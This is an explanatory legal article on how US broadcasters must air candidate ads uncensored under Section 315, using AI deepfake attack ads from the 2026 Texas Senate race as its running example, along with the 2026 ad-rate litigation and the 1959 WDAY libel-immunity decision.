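# Candidate Ads That Broadcasters Must Air Uncensored, and AI-Generated Deception

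## The duty to air candidate ads and the duty to curb deception

A US television or radio station may refuse an ad from a company or an advocacy group, or demand changes before running it. Under federal law, the station cannot refuse or change an ad because of its content if a candidate for public office bought the time. Stations must also make time available to candidates for federal office. These rules are in the Communications Act of 1934, which is enforced by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses stations. Congress had settled their main terms by the early 1970s, decades before a campaign could cheaply produce fake footage of an opponent giving a speech.

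Most states now restrict such footage near elections or require a label on it. A deceptive deepfake, in the sense used here, is realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that falsely shows a person saying or doing something. When a candidate hands one to a station, federal law tells the station to air it while other rules tell it to keep deception off the air. The first obligation is the must-carry duty, meaning the legal duty to air a candidate's ad. (In US cable law the same words usually mean the duty of cable systems to carry local television stations, which is a separate matter.)

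### The Paxton ad

Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, ran for the US Senate in 2026 as the Republican nominee against James Talarico, a Democratic state representative and Presbyterian seminarian. In early September Paxton's campaign released a video called "King James". In it an AI-generated Talarico recites mock scripture saying that God was nonbinary in the beginning, that God created six genders, and that Jesus was a "radical feminist". The fake Talarico also calls himself a Christian who hates Christianity. A narrator says Talarico is wrong for Texas and America, and Paxton appears on screen to say he approved the message.

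Talarico never gave the speech in the ad, but some of its lines draw on things he has said. As The Advocate reported in *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), he has said that God is nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender. He also once called himself a Christian who hates Christianity, but the ad omits his explanation of why he kept returning to the faith. The "six genders" line is based on a 2021 legislative debate in which he discussed chromosomal variation.

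Paxton's supporters thought this was fair. In Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), host Pat Gray argued that Talarico had said all of these things, "Just not right after each other." That would be a decent defence if the campaign had only changed the order, since campaigns have always spliced quotations. But according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the ad also altered some of the wording, and discussing chromosomes is quite different from saying that God decrees six genders. In CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026), Talarico complained that the ad put "words in my mouth".

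Three facts about the ad matter for a broadcaster, and the public record settles none of them completely.

The on-screen approval suggests that the campaign paid for the ad, because federal election law requires that statement in television ads that a candidate authorizes. But news coverage does not reproduce the "paid for by" line, and the exact purchaser could matter. A few days later, Paxton Victory, a joint fundraising committee, made Paxton's first substantial broadcast purchase. Its members include the super PAC that supports him, as Birenbaum reported in *Paxton campaign makes first major ad buy in Senate race* (2026). A super PAC may raise unlimited sums but ordinarily may not coordinate its ads with a candidate.

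The ad circulated online. The San Antonio Current showed it on X and noted that the campaign timed it to the Republican Midterm Convention in Dallas, and a copy went up on YouTube. Birenbaum described a broadcast purchase of about $300,000 a week in the Harlingen, Laredo and Corpus Christi markets, but it was for two different spots about the economy. So there is no good evidence that a station aired "King James" in those weeks. It is best treated as an ad that a Texas station could have received that autumn.

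The coverage does not mention a label, but this is only weak evidence that there was none, since reporters do not always describe small print. Paxton's campaign had labelled AI content before. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted a disclaimer at the end of his primary-season AI video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with Representative Jasmine Crockett.

"King James" is easily confused with an earlier AI ad against Talarico that raises different legal questions. On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released a digital video of nearly a minute and a half, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). In it, an AI-generated Talarico reads out his old social media posts. PolitiFact (2026) pointed out that the posts are real but the footage of him reading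 them is fake. The NRSC said the video carried an AI disclaimer, and KEYT, a California television station, reported that the words "AI GENERATED" appeared on screen. Because a party committee sponsored the video, it is a third-party ad, which a station may refuse. It would still count as a deceptive deepfake in the sense above because it shows Talarico doing something he did not do, even though every word was his.

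Citizens for Sanity also posted AI ads about Talarico in June. Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) covered an August ad by the American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group, that remade Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "daisy" commercial and showed a fake Talarico as a doctor about to operate on a child. These are also third-party ads, even if they helped Paxton.

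### Three federal duties

Suppose the Paxton campaign had sent "King James" to a commercial television station in Corpus Christi and asked to buy time.

The reasonable access provision, Section 312(a)(7) of the Communications Act, allows the FCC to revoke a station's license for "willful or repeated failure" to give or sell reasonable amounts of time to a legally qualified candidate for federal office. A legally qualified candidate is one who, under FCC rules, has announced, is eligible for the office, and has qualified for the ballot or as a write-in. A Senate nominee plainly qualifies. The station could negotiate how much time he got and when, but it could not turn him away or adopt a policy of taking no federal candidates. The Supreme Court upheld this reading in *CBS v. FCC* (1981), a case that began when the three national networks declined to sell President Carter's campaign half an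 hour in December 1979.

Once the ad has run, the equal opportunities rule applies. Under Section 315(a), a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its facilities must offer comparable time to rivals for the same office who ask for it. The FCC's rules give a rival seven days to ask. The FCC defines a "use" as a candidate's identifiable appearance by voice or picture, and Paxton's closing approval is the part of this ad most likely to qualify. If his campaign paid for thirty seconds in the evening, Talarico could buy thirty seconds to a similar audience at a similar price, but he could not demand free time. Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, certain documentaries and live coverage of news events, but not paid ads. A station that showed a clip of "King James" in a genuine news report would therefore not have to offer Talarico time under this rule.

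The deepfake problem arises from the no-censorship rule, which limits what a station may do with an ad's content. When a candidate uses a station, Section 315(a) gives the station "no power of censorship over the material broadcast," even if the material is false or offensive. The Supreme Court therefore held in 1959, in a case about the North Dakota station WDAY, that a station cannot be liable for defamation it has no power to remove.

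People confuse the Act's ban on stations censoring candidates, Section 315(a), with Section 326, which bars the FCC from censoring stations. *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that Section 326 has never stopped the FCC from considering past programming when it decides whether a licensee serves the public interest. But the section does make the FCC unlikely to rule on whether a particular ad is true before it airs.

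The duties also cover different races. Reasonable access protects only candidates for president, the Senate and the House, while the no-censorship rule protects candidates for every public office, down to the school board, once a station has let them on the air. Section 315(a) itself does not require stations to let anyone on.

In another Texas ad, posted the same month, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who was running for re-election, used AI footage of his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, proposing taxes at a football game. Because the office is a state one, a station could have declined to sell any time in the race. If it had sold time, it could not have accepted Patrick's gentler ads and rejected the one with the fake Goodwin, so long as the ad was a use by Patrick. A station does not have the option of declining to sell time for "King James." A broadcaster can avoid candidate deepfakes altogether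 in state and local races, if it gives up the revenue, but not in federal ones.

### Which carriers the duties bind

Covered carriers are broadcast stations, together with cable, satellite television and satellite radio operators for the programming they control.

| Carrier | Reasonable access (federal races) | Equal opportunities | No censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial radio and TV stations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
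| Noncommercial educational stations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cable operators | No | Yes, for programming they control | Yes, for programming they control |
| Satellite TV | Yes | Yes, for programming it controls | Yes, for programming it controls |
| Satellite radio | Yes | Yes, for programming it controls | Yes, for programming it controls |
| Cable networks (CNN, Fox News, ESPN) | No | No direct duty | No direct duty |
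| Websites, social media, streaming services | No | No | No |

Sections 315 and 312(a)(7) apply unevenly because of how they were drafted. Section 315 defines "broadcasting station" to include a cable system, but Section 312(a)(7) has no matching definition, so cable operators must not censor candidates' ads but need not accept them. Congress told the FCC in 1992 to apply both sections to satellite television, and the FCC extended them to satellite radio through its own rules. Noncommercial stations have been exempt from Section 312(a)(7)'s reasonable access requirement since 2000, and a separate law bars them from selling political ads.

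The law is least settled for cable networks. The FCC regulates the cable operator that delivers CNN to homes, chiefly for the local advertising slots the operator fills itself, but it does not license CNN. The same thirty-second ad can therefore be protected in a slot sold by the local cable company but not in one sold by the network. CNN rejected a Trump campaign ad in October 2019, and the FCC did not penalize the network.

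The Supreme Court has justified treating broadcasters this way because more people want frequencies than there are frequencies available. The government may therefore attach public duties to a broadcast license that it could not impose on a newspaper. The Congressional Research Service traces this reasoning from a 1943 case through *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), and notes that the Court added a limit in 1984, when it required restrictions on broadcast content to be narrowly tailored to a substantial governmental interest. Scarcity gives little support for imposing the same duties on YouTube, where "King James" was available.

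### The duty against deception

The older source of the duty to curb deception is the FCC's 1960 policy statement on programming, which told licensees to take "all reasonable measures to eliminate any false, misleading, or deceptive matter" from advertising and said they could not delegate the job. Taken alone, that duty would cover a fabricated sermon. But a policy statement cannot override an act of Congress, and Section 315(a) bars stations from censoring candidate ads, so they lack the power they would need to comply. The 1960 duty still applies to third-party ads. A station that received the American Principles Project's daisy remake could investigate it, ask for changes or refuse it, and would have a hard time convincing the FCC that it had to air the ad.

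The FCC's other tools do not address deceptive footage in candidate ads. Its news distortion policy covers only the deliberate falsification of news reports, and complainants need evidence from outside the broadcast, such as instructions from management. Section 317 of the Act requires stations to disclose who paid for material, but not whether the footage is genuine. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring on-air disclosure of AI content in political ads.

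State law is the newer source of the duty to curb deception. According to Walker's *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026), about 31 states regulate political deepfakes, and most of them require disclosure. Penalties range from small fines to felony charges, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. The statutes differ in whether they target the ad's maker or the outlet that distributes it.

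A 2019 Texas law, one of the oldest of its kind, made it a misdemeanor to create a deepfake video with intent to deceive and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, in order to hurt a candidate or sway the result. The penalty is up to a year in jail. The law would have done little about "King James" because the campaign released the video about eight weeks before the November vote and, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad*, the ban covers state races but not federal ones. Goodwin did file a criminal complaint against Patrick under the same law, so two deepfakes from the same month and state, both aimed at Democratic nominees, were in quite different legal positions.

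### The scale in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, began counting AI ads this election cycle. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), published on May 28, put spending on these ads at $19.7 million or more, about 1% of all spending in congressional and gubernatorial races up to then. By September 4, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the count had risen from 33 ads to at least 164, and spending had reached just under $80 million. The project calls both spending figures undercounts.

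Some of the growth may come from a wider search. In May the researchers said they were following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for deepfakes. By September they were also watching for AI visuals more generally.

A search for disclaimers finds labelled ads most easily, so the undercount is probably largest among unlabelled ads, which worry regulators most. But the category of ads "generated or enhanced through the use of AI" also includes visuals that mislead nobody, so an ad with an AI-generated wheat field counts the same as one with an AI-generated opponent.

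These totals also do not separate candidate ads from third-party ads, or television ads from internet ads, the two distinctions that matter most to a station. Of the AI ads against Talarico described above, only "King James" came from a candidate, so it is the only one a Texas broadcaster could not have refused.

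## Deciding whether an ad is protected

The no-censorship rule protects an ad only if it passes three tests. The buyer must be a legally qualified candidate or the candidate's authorized committee. That candidate must appear in the ad by identifiable voice or picture. The ad must run in time that a covered carrier controls. If the ad fails any of these tests, the station may refuse it for its content, even if the station would have to air the identical video for a different buyer. Whether the footage is genuine does not affect the ad's protection.

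### Who is buying the time

Checking who bought the ad is a sensible first step, because the order form usually settles the matter. The *Guide to Political Broadcasting Rules* (2026), a handbook by Lerman Senter, a Washington law firm that advises broadcasters, adds detail to the test for a legally qualified candidate. Filing for the ballot counts as a public announcement, and eligibility covers matters such as age and residency. A write-in candidate must make a "substantial showing" of a genuine campaign, with evidence such as a headquarters, speeches and press releases, and activity across the area the office serves. A website and social media accounts help but are not enough on their own.

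The requirement to campaign matters more now that anyone can generate a campaign site and a fake video of an opponent in an afternoon. A prankster who declared a write-in run for Congress could not force stations to air the video without also going out and campaigning.

Whether a person is a legally qualified candidate can depend on the date. In some states, nobody qualifies until the election board publishes its list of qualified candidates. In states that nominate by caucus or convention, a person seeking any office other than president or vice president cannot qualify more than 90 days before it is held. A station could therefore refuse a deepfake ad early in a campaign and have to run the same ad a month later.

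Candidates rarely buy airtime personally. Campaign finance law requires each federal candidate to designate a principal campaign committee in writing. The candidate may authorize other committees, but generally not one that supports more than one candidate. Committees set up solely for joint fundraising are an exception, and most of the 2026 litigation described below concerns that exception and the position of party committees.

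### Whether the candidate appears

Lerman Senter defines a "use" as a "positive" appearance, outside the exempt news programs, by a legally qualified candidate whose voice or picture is readily identifiable.

An appearance covered by a news exemption is not a use, so a newsroom that reports on a deepfake can cut or annotate it as it likes. Talk shows are less certain to be exempt. In guidance issued in January, the FCC (2026) said it had seen no evidence that any late-night or daytime talk show then on the air would qualify for the news interview exemption.

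An ad is a use only if the sponsoring candidate is identifiable in it. If a narrator talks over fake footage of an opponent and the sponsoring candidate is neither seen nor heard, the ad is not a use, even though the candidate paid for it, and the station may refuse it. Such ads are rare in federal races because a candidate who wants the discounted rate for an ad that mentions an opponent must include a personal approval statement. On television, that means a picture of the candidate and a printed statement for at least four seconds. Federal law does not require this of candidates for state and local office, so their campaigns can easily produce attack ads that are not protected.

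A station should assume that a clear closing approval is enough to protect an ad, even if it lasts only four seconds. Lerman Senter warns that a "fleeting" appearance may not qualify. But if the approval statement did not count, a large share of federal attack ads would lose their protection, and stations would have to vet ads they have long assumed they could not censor.

In 1950 a federal appeals court decided *Felix v. Westinghouse Radio Stations*, a defamation suit over a speech that a party official, who was not a candidate, gave on Philadelphia radio. The court held that Section 315 covered only candidates' personal use of a station, so the stations had been free to censor the speech and were not immune from the suit. The FCC repeated that language in its 1984 primer on political broadcasting. But the FCC did not read "personal" to mean that the candidate had to be campaigning. In the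 1970s it had treated broadcasts of Ronald Reagan's old films as uses of a station, so a station that showed one had to offer his rivals airtime.

In 1991 the FCC narrowed the definition of a use to appearances that the candidate controlled, approved or sponsored. As the Fourth Circuit's *Brown v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) recounts, the 1991 order also established that an attack ad using a candidate's voice or picture is not a use by the candidate under attack. In 1992 the FCC decided that friendly ads from independent groups were not uses either. In 1994 it dropped the control requirement and again counted any positive, identifiable appearance, whoever arranged it, but it still excluded disparaging ones. The definition in Lerman Senter's guide comes from the 1994 version.

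Without that exclusion, the statute would protect deepfakes of candidates. Suppose a super PAC bought time for an ad in which a fake James Talarico confessed to a crime. If his likeness made the ad his use, the station would have "no power of censorship" over the forgery, and his opponents could demand comparable time because he had "appeared". The exclusion prevents both results. It also means that if the ad showed only the fake Talarico, he could not claim time to reply to it.

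### Where the ad will run

This test takes the least time, and the carrier table in the previous section covers most of it. The law is least settled for cable networks, but the FCC's January guidance helps a little by stating that the equal opportunities regulations do not apply to "cable channels".

Station groups increasingly sell packages that combine airtime with banner ads and streaming spots. Lerman Senter notes that the discounted-rate rules do not cover digital-only time, and a station's website does not count as a broadcasting station under the no-censorship rule. One order can therefore include both protected and unprotected copies of the same video.

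### Cloned voices and AI likenesses

It seems that neither the FCC nor any court has ruled on whether a candidate appears in an ad if his campaign cannot get him into a studio and has software generate his face and voice for the closing approval. The orders that define a use predate the technology by decades.

The better view is that a candidate does appear in an ad that uses an AI-generated version of his voice or image. The FCC's test is whether the audience can identify the candidate, and it has never required a live or recent performance. A photograph counts, and so did Reagan's performance as a cowboy. The opposite rule would also be hard to apply, because a station would have to determine whether a voice was genuine before it knew whether it could censor the ad.

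A candidate who orders a clone of himself, approves it and pays to broadcast it is plainly the one using the station. The best argument against this view relies on the word "personal" in *Felix* and the 1984 primer, but the court was distinguishing candidates from their supporters. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the federal robocall law, but that ruling has limited weight here because Congress put the word "artificial" in that law and not in Section 315.

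For radio, the Communications Act requires the approval statement to be a "personal audio statement by the candidate", and a cloned voice may well fail that requirement. The television rule is looser and accepts a "photographic or similar image". A candidate whose statement is defective would lose the discounted rate, but would not obviously lose the protection of the no-censorship rule, which is in a different subsection and does not require an approval statement. A campaign can avoid the question by having the candidate record the statement.

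A harder case is a flattering AI video of a candidate that a supporter makes and broadcasts without asking the candidate. Since 1994, a positive appearance has not needed the candidate's approval to entitle rivals to equal time, so the video could entitle them to it if an AI image counts as a picture. The station would still not have to run the video, because the supporter is not a candidate.

The other is a fake in which the rival looks good, such as a forged clip of them graciously withdrawing from the race or endorsing the sponsor. The FCC wrote the disparagement exclusion with attack ads in mind, and this clip doesn't openly attack anyone. Still, it would be perverse to call it the rival's use, since the rival had no part in it and it damages their candidacy. "Disparaging" should probably cover a forgery that harms its subject, whatever its tone. There appears to be no ruling on this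 either.

### The 2026 dispute over party and joint fundraising ads

The legal fight over who counts as the buyer has been about money. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, Section 315(b) caps what a station may charge for a candidate's use at its lowest unit charge, the rate its most favored commercial advertiser pays for the same class and length of time.

On March 30, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau issued a notice to "remind" stations who gets that rate (FCC, 2026). It listed authorized committees, including those that engage in joint fundraising, and ads that are coordinated expenditures, which a party pays for in consultation with a candidate's campaign. Ads that a party buys independently do not qualify.

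Democratic candidates Sherrod Brown, Jon Ossoff, Roy Cooper and Kristen McDonald Rivet objected, as did the Television Bureau of Advertising (TVB), the trade association for local television stations. The candidates complained that cheaper airtime would let Republican committees run more ads against them, and the stations stood to lose revenue. The stakes rose in June, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on spending that parties coordinate with candidates. *Supreme Court Decision Renews Focus on Political Advertising and Lowest Unit Charge*, by the law firm Wiley, connected the ruling to the rate dispute. Before the ruling, according to a dissent by Justice Kagan, coordinated party spending had never exceeded 1% of total campaign spending in House races.

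In an August order rejecting TVB's petition, the FCC (2026) maintained that the notice "broke no new ground" and matched industry practice. Lerman Senter's guide, dated the same month as the notice, offers some support for this. It tells stations that coordinated spots get the discounted rate if they comply with election rules. The evidence for joint fundraising committees is weaker. The National Association of Broadcasters' 2024 handbook described these committees' requests as a recent development and told stations to consult a lawyer.

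The FCC also could not cite any earlier written ruling. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2026) dissented from an order that would have dismissed the candidates' challenge. She objected that the notice relied on unwritten staff advice and that the later orders relied on the notice. In 2025, the Solicitor General also told the Supreme Court that the statute requires low rates for candidate spending but not for party spending, "whether coordinated or independent."

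On August 25 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the notice aside by two votes to one. The majority relied on the phrase "use of any broadcasting station by any person who is a legally qualified candidate". It held that using a station means actively employing it, not just authorizing what someone else does. Someone else's ad can therefore be the candidate's use only if that person acts on the candidate's behalf. A party cannot be any one candidate's authorized committee because it supports many candidates. A joint fundraising committee can be an authorized committee, but "solely for the purpose of joint fundraising", which in the court's view does not include buying ads. Election rules also divide such a committee's expenses among its members, so much of the money behind an ad may legally belong to a party or another group.

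Judge Wilkinson argued in dissent that the court had no jurisdiction while the full FCC was still considering the candidates' application for review. He also regarded a coordinated ad as a candidate speaking through a party, and thought the First Amendment weighed against charging more for such speech.

On September 4, the day the 60-day window opened, the Supreme Court stayed the ruling until it disposes of any petition for full review (*National Republican Congressional Committee, et al. v. Sherrod Brown, et al*, 2026, No. 26A274). Justice Jackson dissented. According to The Desk's *Supreme Court restores lower political ad rates for party committees* (2026), the Court found that the Fourth Circuit probably lacked jurisdiction because the FCC had not yet ruled on the application. The Court did not decide who gets the lower rate.

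The candidates then asked the appeals court to force the FCC to rule. Meltzer, Burgett, Reed and colleagues (2026) reported in *FCC Seeks Comment on Application for Review of Lowest Unit Charge* that the Media Bureau opened the application for public comment on September 15, the day its response was due in court. The appeals court then ordered a decision by October 9. The Supreme Court stayed that order on October 8 and extended the stay the following week. According to MAB's *This Week In Regulation For Broadcasters* (2026), a broadcasters' association bulletin, the reason was that the Communications Act requires the FCC to act on every application but sets no deadline, and the lower court had allowed it 48 hours. The notice therefore governed rates for the rest of the election season, though no court had upheld it.

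### Does the price ruling decide who is protected?

No court has been asked this directly. TVB raised it in its April petition, which Gomez attached to her statement. TVB pointed out that the notice does not mention the no-censorship rule. A station that receives an allegedly defamatory "authorized" ad must therefore either run it as though it were a candidate's and risk a court finding that it was free to refuse, or refuse it and risk an FCC penalty. TVB also asked whether these ads now carry a right of reasonable access.

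There is a good case that the answer on price also applies to censorship. Both subsections concern a legally qualified candidate's "use" of a station, and the FCC's rules give the word a single definition for equal opportunities and rates. The Fourth Circuit also supported its reading of the price clause with language from *Felix*, a case about censorship and liability. *Respondents' Opposition to Application for a Stay*, the Supreme Court brief by Fox, Medina and colleagues, states the candidates' position in a heading: "Party expenditures are party use, not candidate use." If that is correct for Section 315(b), it is awkward to say that the same ad is a candidate's use for Section 315(a).

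The same logic can favor the committees. The statute gives the candidate's rate only to a candidate's use. If the Media Bureau is right that a coordinated ad gets that rate, the ad must be the candidate's use, and the station would have no power to censor it.

But an ad that doesn't qualify for the discounted rate may still be a use. The majority confined its conclusion to entitlement to the rate, and much of its reasoning is about whose money paid for the ad. Payment matters for a discount but much less under Section 315(a), which protects a candidate who appears on free time as fully as one who pays. Lerman Senter gives the example of a candidate who appears in commercials for a car dealership he or she owns. Those spots don't get the discounted rate because they have nothing to do with the campaign, but they are uses, and rivals can claim time because of them. The court also relied on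 the FCC's 1992 treatment of friendly independent ads, but the FCC broadened the definition of use two years later, so the 1992 order is poor evidence of what a use is, though still good evidence of who gets the rate.

When a candidate and a party pay for an ad together, the majority suggested treating the candidate's share as the candidate's use and the party's share as the party's. That works for billing, but a station cannot apply the no-censorship rule to only part of a deepfake. *Felix* does not settle whether such an ad is protected, because the speaker there was a party official, whereas a coordinated ad may show the nominee on screen approving it.

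So the Fourth Circuit's reading fits the price clause better than the no-censorship clause. Whether the party gets the discount on a coordinated ad does not by itself determine whether a station may refuse the ad.

### The same video from four buyers

Suppose a commercial television station is offered a thirty-second ad for a Senate race in October 2026. For twenty-five seconds, a fake version of one candidate gives a speech the real candidate never gave. Then the opposing nominee appears and says he approves the message.

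| Buyer | Lowest rate under the March notice | Lowest rate on the Fourth Circuit's reading | No-censorship protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee's principal campaign committee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party committee, coordinating with the nominee | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| Joint fundraising committee with a party or PAC among its members | Yes, if the nominee has authorized it | No | Unsettled |
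| Super PAC | No | No | No |

If the nominee's own committee buys the ad, the station must air it, and his opponent may buy comparable time. The 2026 litigation does not affect this.

If the party committee buys the ad, the station should first find out whether the party coordinated with the nominee. The notice excludes independent party spending from the rate, and a station may treat an independent party ad like a super PAC's. If there was coordination, the party's strongest argument is that the nominee appears in the ad and chose to use the station. The station's strongest argument is that a party cannot be the nominee's authorized committee. Judge Wynn, concurring in the August decision, added that the statutory approval statement must say the candidate's authorized committee paid for the broadcast, which would be untrue for a party's ad.

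The joint fundraising committee has a somewhat better claim, since the nominee can formally designate it as authorized. Super PACs and candidates can belong to the same joint fundraising committee as a result of two 2024 Federal Election Commission proceedings, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Brown, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission, et al* (2026). Paxton Victory, which made the Paxton campaign's first large broadcast purchase, is one such committee. If such a committee's ads are protected, a super PAC could help pay for a deepfake that the station could have rejected if the super PAC had bought the time itself.

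In both unsettled cases, the station can ask the nominee's principal campaign committee to place and pay for the order. If the committee does, the ad is clearly a candidate ad. If it refuses, the station has to decide with its lawyer which risk to take.

The super PAC could not lawfully arrange for the nominee to record the ending, because it may not coordinate with him. If it copied the video from his website instead, it would have a separate problem under election law, but the nominee would still appear positively and identifiably. Under the 1994 definition, his opponent may therefore have a claim to airtime if the station runs the spot. The station does not have to run it, because the nominee has not asked to use the station and a super PAC has no right of its own to do so. If the station airs the fake anyway, it may be liable for it.

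## Why a station is not liable for what a candidate's ad says

The victim of a defamatory broadcast can ordinarily sue the station as well as the speaker. If this applied to candidate ads, a station that sold time for "King James" would have to air the ad and might then owe James Talarico damages for airing it. Broadcaster immunity prevents this by freeing stations from liability for the content of candidate ads they may not censor. Section 315 does not include this immunity. The Supreme Court inferred it from the no-censorship rule in a 5–4 decision in a case about an elderly candidate with almost no support.

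### A. C. Townley's speech

Townley had founded the Nonpartisan League, a farmers' movement that did well in North Dakota and Minnesota elections in the late 1910s. In 1956, he ran for the US Senate as an independent against Milton Young, the Republican incumbent, and Quentin Burdick, a Democrat. Young and Burdick both filmed speeches at WDAY, a radio and television broadcaster in Fargo. Townley asked for the same opportunity, and the equal opportunities rule entitled him to it.

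The North Dakota Supreme Court's *Farmers Educational & Cooperative Union of America v. WDAY, Inc.* (1958) describes what happened next. Townley submitted a script. WDAY told him that it believed some of his statements were false, that they were libelous if false, and that it would air them only if he demanded it under Section 315. He did, and the speech ran on October 29. In it he said his opponents took orders from the Farmers Union, an agricultural organization whose leaders would "establish a Communist Farmers Union Soviet right here in North Dakota." In the election eight days later, he received 937 votes, about 0.4% of the total.

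The Farmers Union sued Townley and WDAY for $100,000, half of it for lost dues and contributions. Its lawyer was Burdick, one of the two candidates Townley had attacked. WDAY conceded that the words were libelous on their face but relied on Section 315 and a state statute protecting broadcasters. The trial judge held that the state statute violated the North Dakota constitution but accepted the Section 315 defense. The state supreme court affirmed, four to one, and the Farmers Union took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

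### What stations risked before 1959

WDAY had good reason to want a formal demand, because in 1956 it was unclear whether a station could legally cut a libel from a candidate's speech, or whether it would be liable for airing one.

The first court to consider the question, Nebraska's supreme court in *Sorensen v. Wood* (1932), held that the ban on censorship protected only the political and partisan character of a candidate's words. A station could therefore remove libel, and was liable if it didn't. Several courts took the same approach. One federal court in Missouri even held a local station responsible for a remark on a network program from New York, though the station had no warning of the remark and no way to stop it.

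The FCC took the opposite view in 1948. A station in Port Huron, Michigan, had sold a series of broadcasts to a city commissioner running for re-election. It read his first script, judged it defamatory, and cancelled his series and his rivals'. Two candidates complained. The FCC found that the station had violated Section 315 and that the section's ban on censorship was absolute. It added that stations need not fear state libel suits, because federal law overrode state law on the matter. According to Reinke's *Libel and Slander* (1959), the FCC compared stations to telegraph companies, which must accept all messages. The FCC still renewed the station's license, because the law had been unclear.

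The part about libel suits was only an opinion, because the Port Huron station had never aired the speech and nobody had sued it. The owner of a Houston station sued to annul the opinion, but a three-judge federal court dismissed the case in *Houston Post Co. v. United States* (1948). The FCC's lawyer had assured the judges that the agency was only giving its view of the statute, though the judges doubted that the view was right. *Political Defamation*, an article that Berry and Goodrich wrote that year as law students in Florida, described the resulting choice as "civil suit or industrial death", with "industrial death" meaning the loss of the license.

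The FCC repeated its position in 1951, in a case about a New Orleans station that had refused to air a mayoral candidate's speech. Time magazine wrote that the ruling might return campaigning to "the pre-radio era".

### Justice Black's two answers

The U.S. Supreme Court began its decision in *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959) by considering whether a station may delete defamatory statements from a candidate's speech. The Farmers Union argued that removing libel was not censorship. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, replied that "censorship" ordinarily covers "any examination of thought or expression" meant to keep objectionable material from the public, and that nothing showed Congress had meant the word more narrowly.

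He also gave practical reasons. It is rarely clear whether a statement is defamatory, and it is even harder to tell whether it would support a lawsuit, because that depends on defences such as truth and fair comment. A station would have to decide both questions in the middle of a campaign. Out of caution, it might cut anything faintly objectionable, or it could deliberately weaken the speech of a candidate it opposed and blame the libel laws. Courts could not correct a wrongful cut before the election.

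All nine justices agreed that WDAY could not have cut the speech. They divided over whether it could be liable for airing it.

Black thought it "unconscionable" to punish a station for doing what the statute required. In 1926 the Senate had approved an express immunity from civil and criminal liability, but a conference committee deleted it without explanation. Black admitted that this history favored the Farmers Union. But he noted that Congress had repeatedly refused to let stations censor libel, and that it had amended Section 315 knowing that the FCC read an immunity into it.

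The Farmers Union suggested that stations could protect themselves by buying insurance or by refusing all candidates. Black answered that Section 315 barred stations from charging candidates extra, so they would probably have to absorb the cost of insurance. Refusing all candidates would take political debate off the air, and the section was meant to encourage that debate. State libel law interfered with this federal purpose, so it had to give way under preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. In federal races, this part of the opinion is stronger today than in 1959, because the reasonable access duty now prevents stations from refusing the candidates.

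### Justice Frankfurter's dissent

Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting with Justices Harlan, Whittaker and Stewart, thought the majority had decided what was fair when it should have asked whether Congress had displaced state law. Congress had considered granting stations immunity many times but had never done so. In 1952 a conference committee dropped a House proposal, saying the relevant committees had not studied the subject adequately. Frankfurter took this as evidence of indecision, not approval of the FCC's reading.

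He also thought the FCC's reading was weaker than Black made it sound. Only two of the five commissioners in the Port Huron case had clearly endorsed the immunity. The FCC had called the conclusion "inescapable" in 1948, but in 1958 it said only that stations "might be absolved".

Frankfurter doubted that federal and state law conflicted much. About forty states had given broadcasters some statutory privilege, and no state court had ever held a station liable after finding that it could not censor. He thought North Dakota's courts might well have excused WDAY under state law. Black replied in a footnote that this was not a safe assumption, because the trial judge had just struck down the state's immunity statute.

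Frankfurter's last point, that a station held liable under state law could obey both laws by airing the speech and paying the damages, is the hardest to answer. Libel law would make political broadcasts less profitable without forbidding them, and the Communications Act does not guarantee profits. When neither the station nor the victim could have prevented the harm, a state might reasonably put the loss on the company that spread the libel. Black responded by predicting that stations would turn candidates away if that was the only way to avoid liability. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence of how stations had behaved in states with strict libel laws.

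In the comment *Constitutional Law*, Helm (1960) thought the dissent was "perhaps correct on technical grounds" but unfair to stations that had relied on the FCC.

The dissent's criticism of the FCC's role has some force again, because in 2024 federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, made this argument about Section 315 in comments on the FCC's treatment of talk shows. The change probably does not endanger *WDAY* itself, because the Supreme Court interpreted the statute itself and relied only partly on the FCC's view, and Congress has since amended Section 315 several times without removing the immunity. But an FCC ruling extending the immunity to deepfakes would not bind a court.

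### Who has the immunity, and for what

Only those bound by the no-censorship rule have this immunity. Davis Wright Tremaine (2010), a law firm that advises broadcasters, wrote that stations and cable operators have "absolute immunity" for anything said in a candidate's ad. A station that aired the "King James" ad and also posted it on its website would be immune only for the broadcast.

Under the Third Circuit's ruling in *Felix*, a station that mistakes a third party's ad for a candidate's may have to defend the ad's contents in court.

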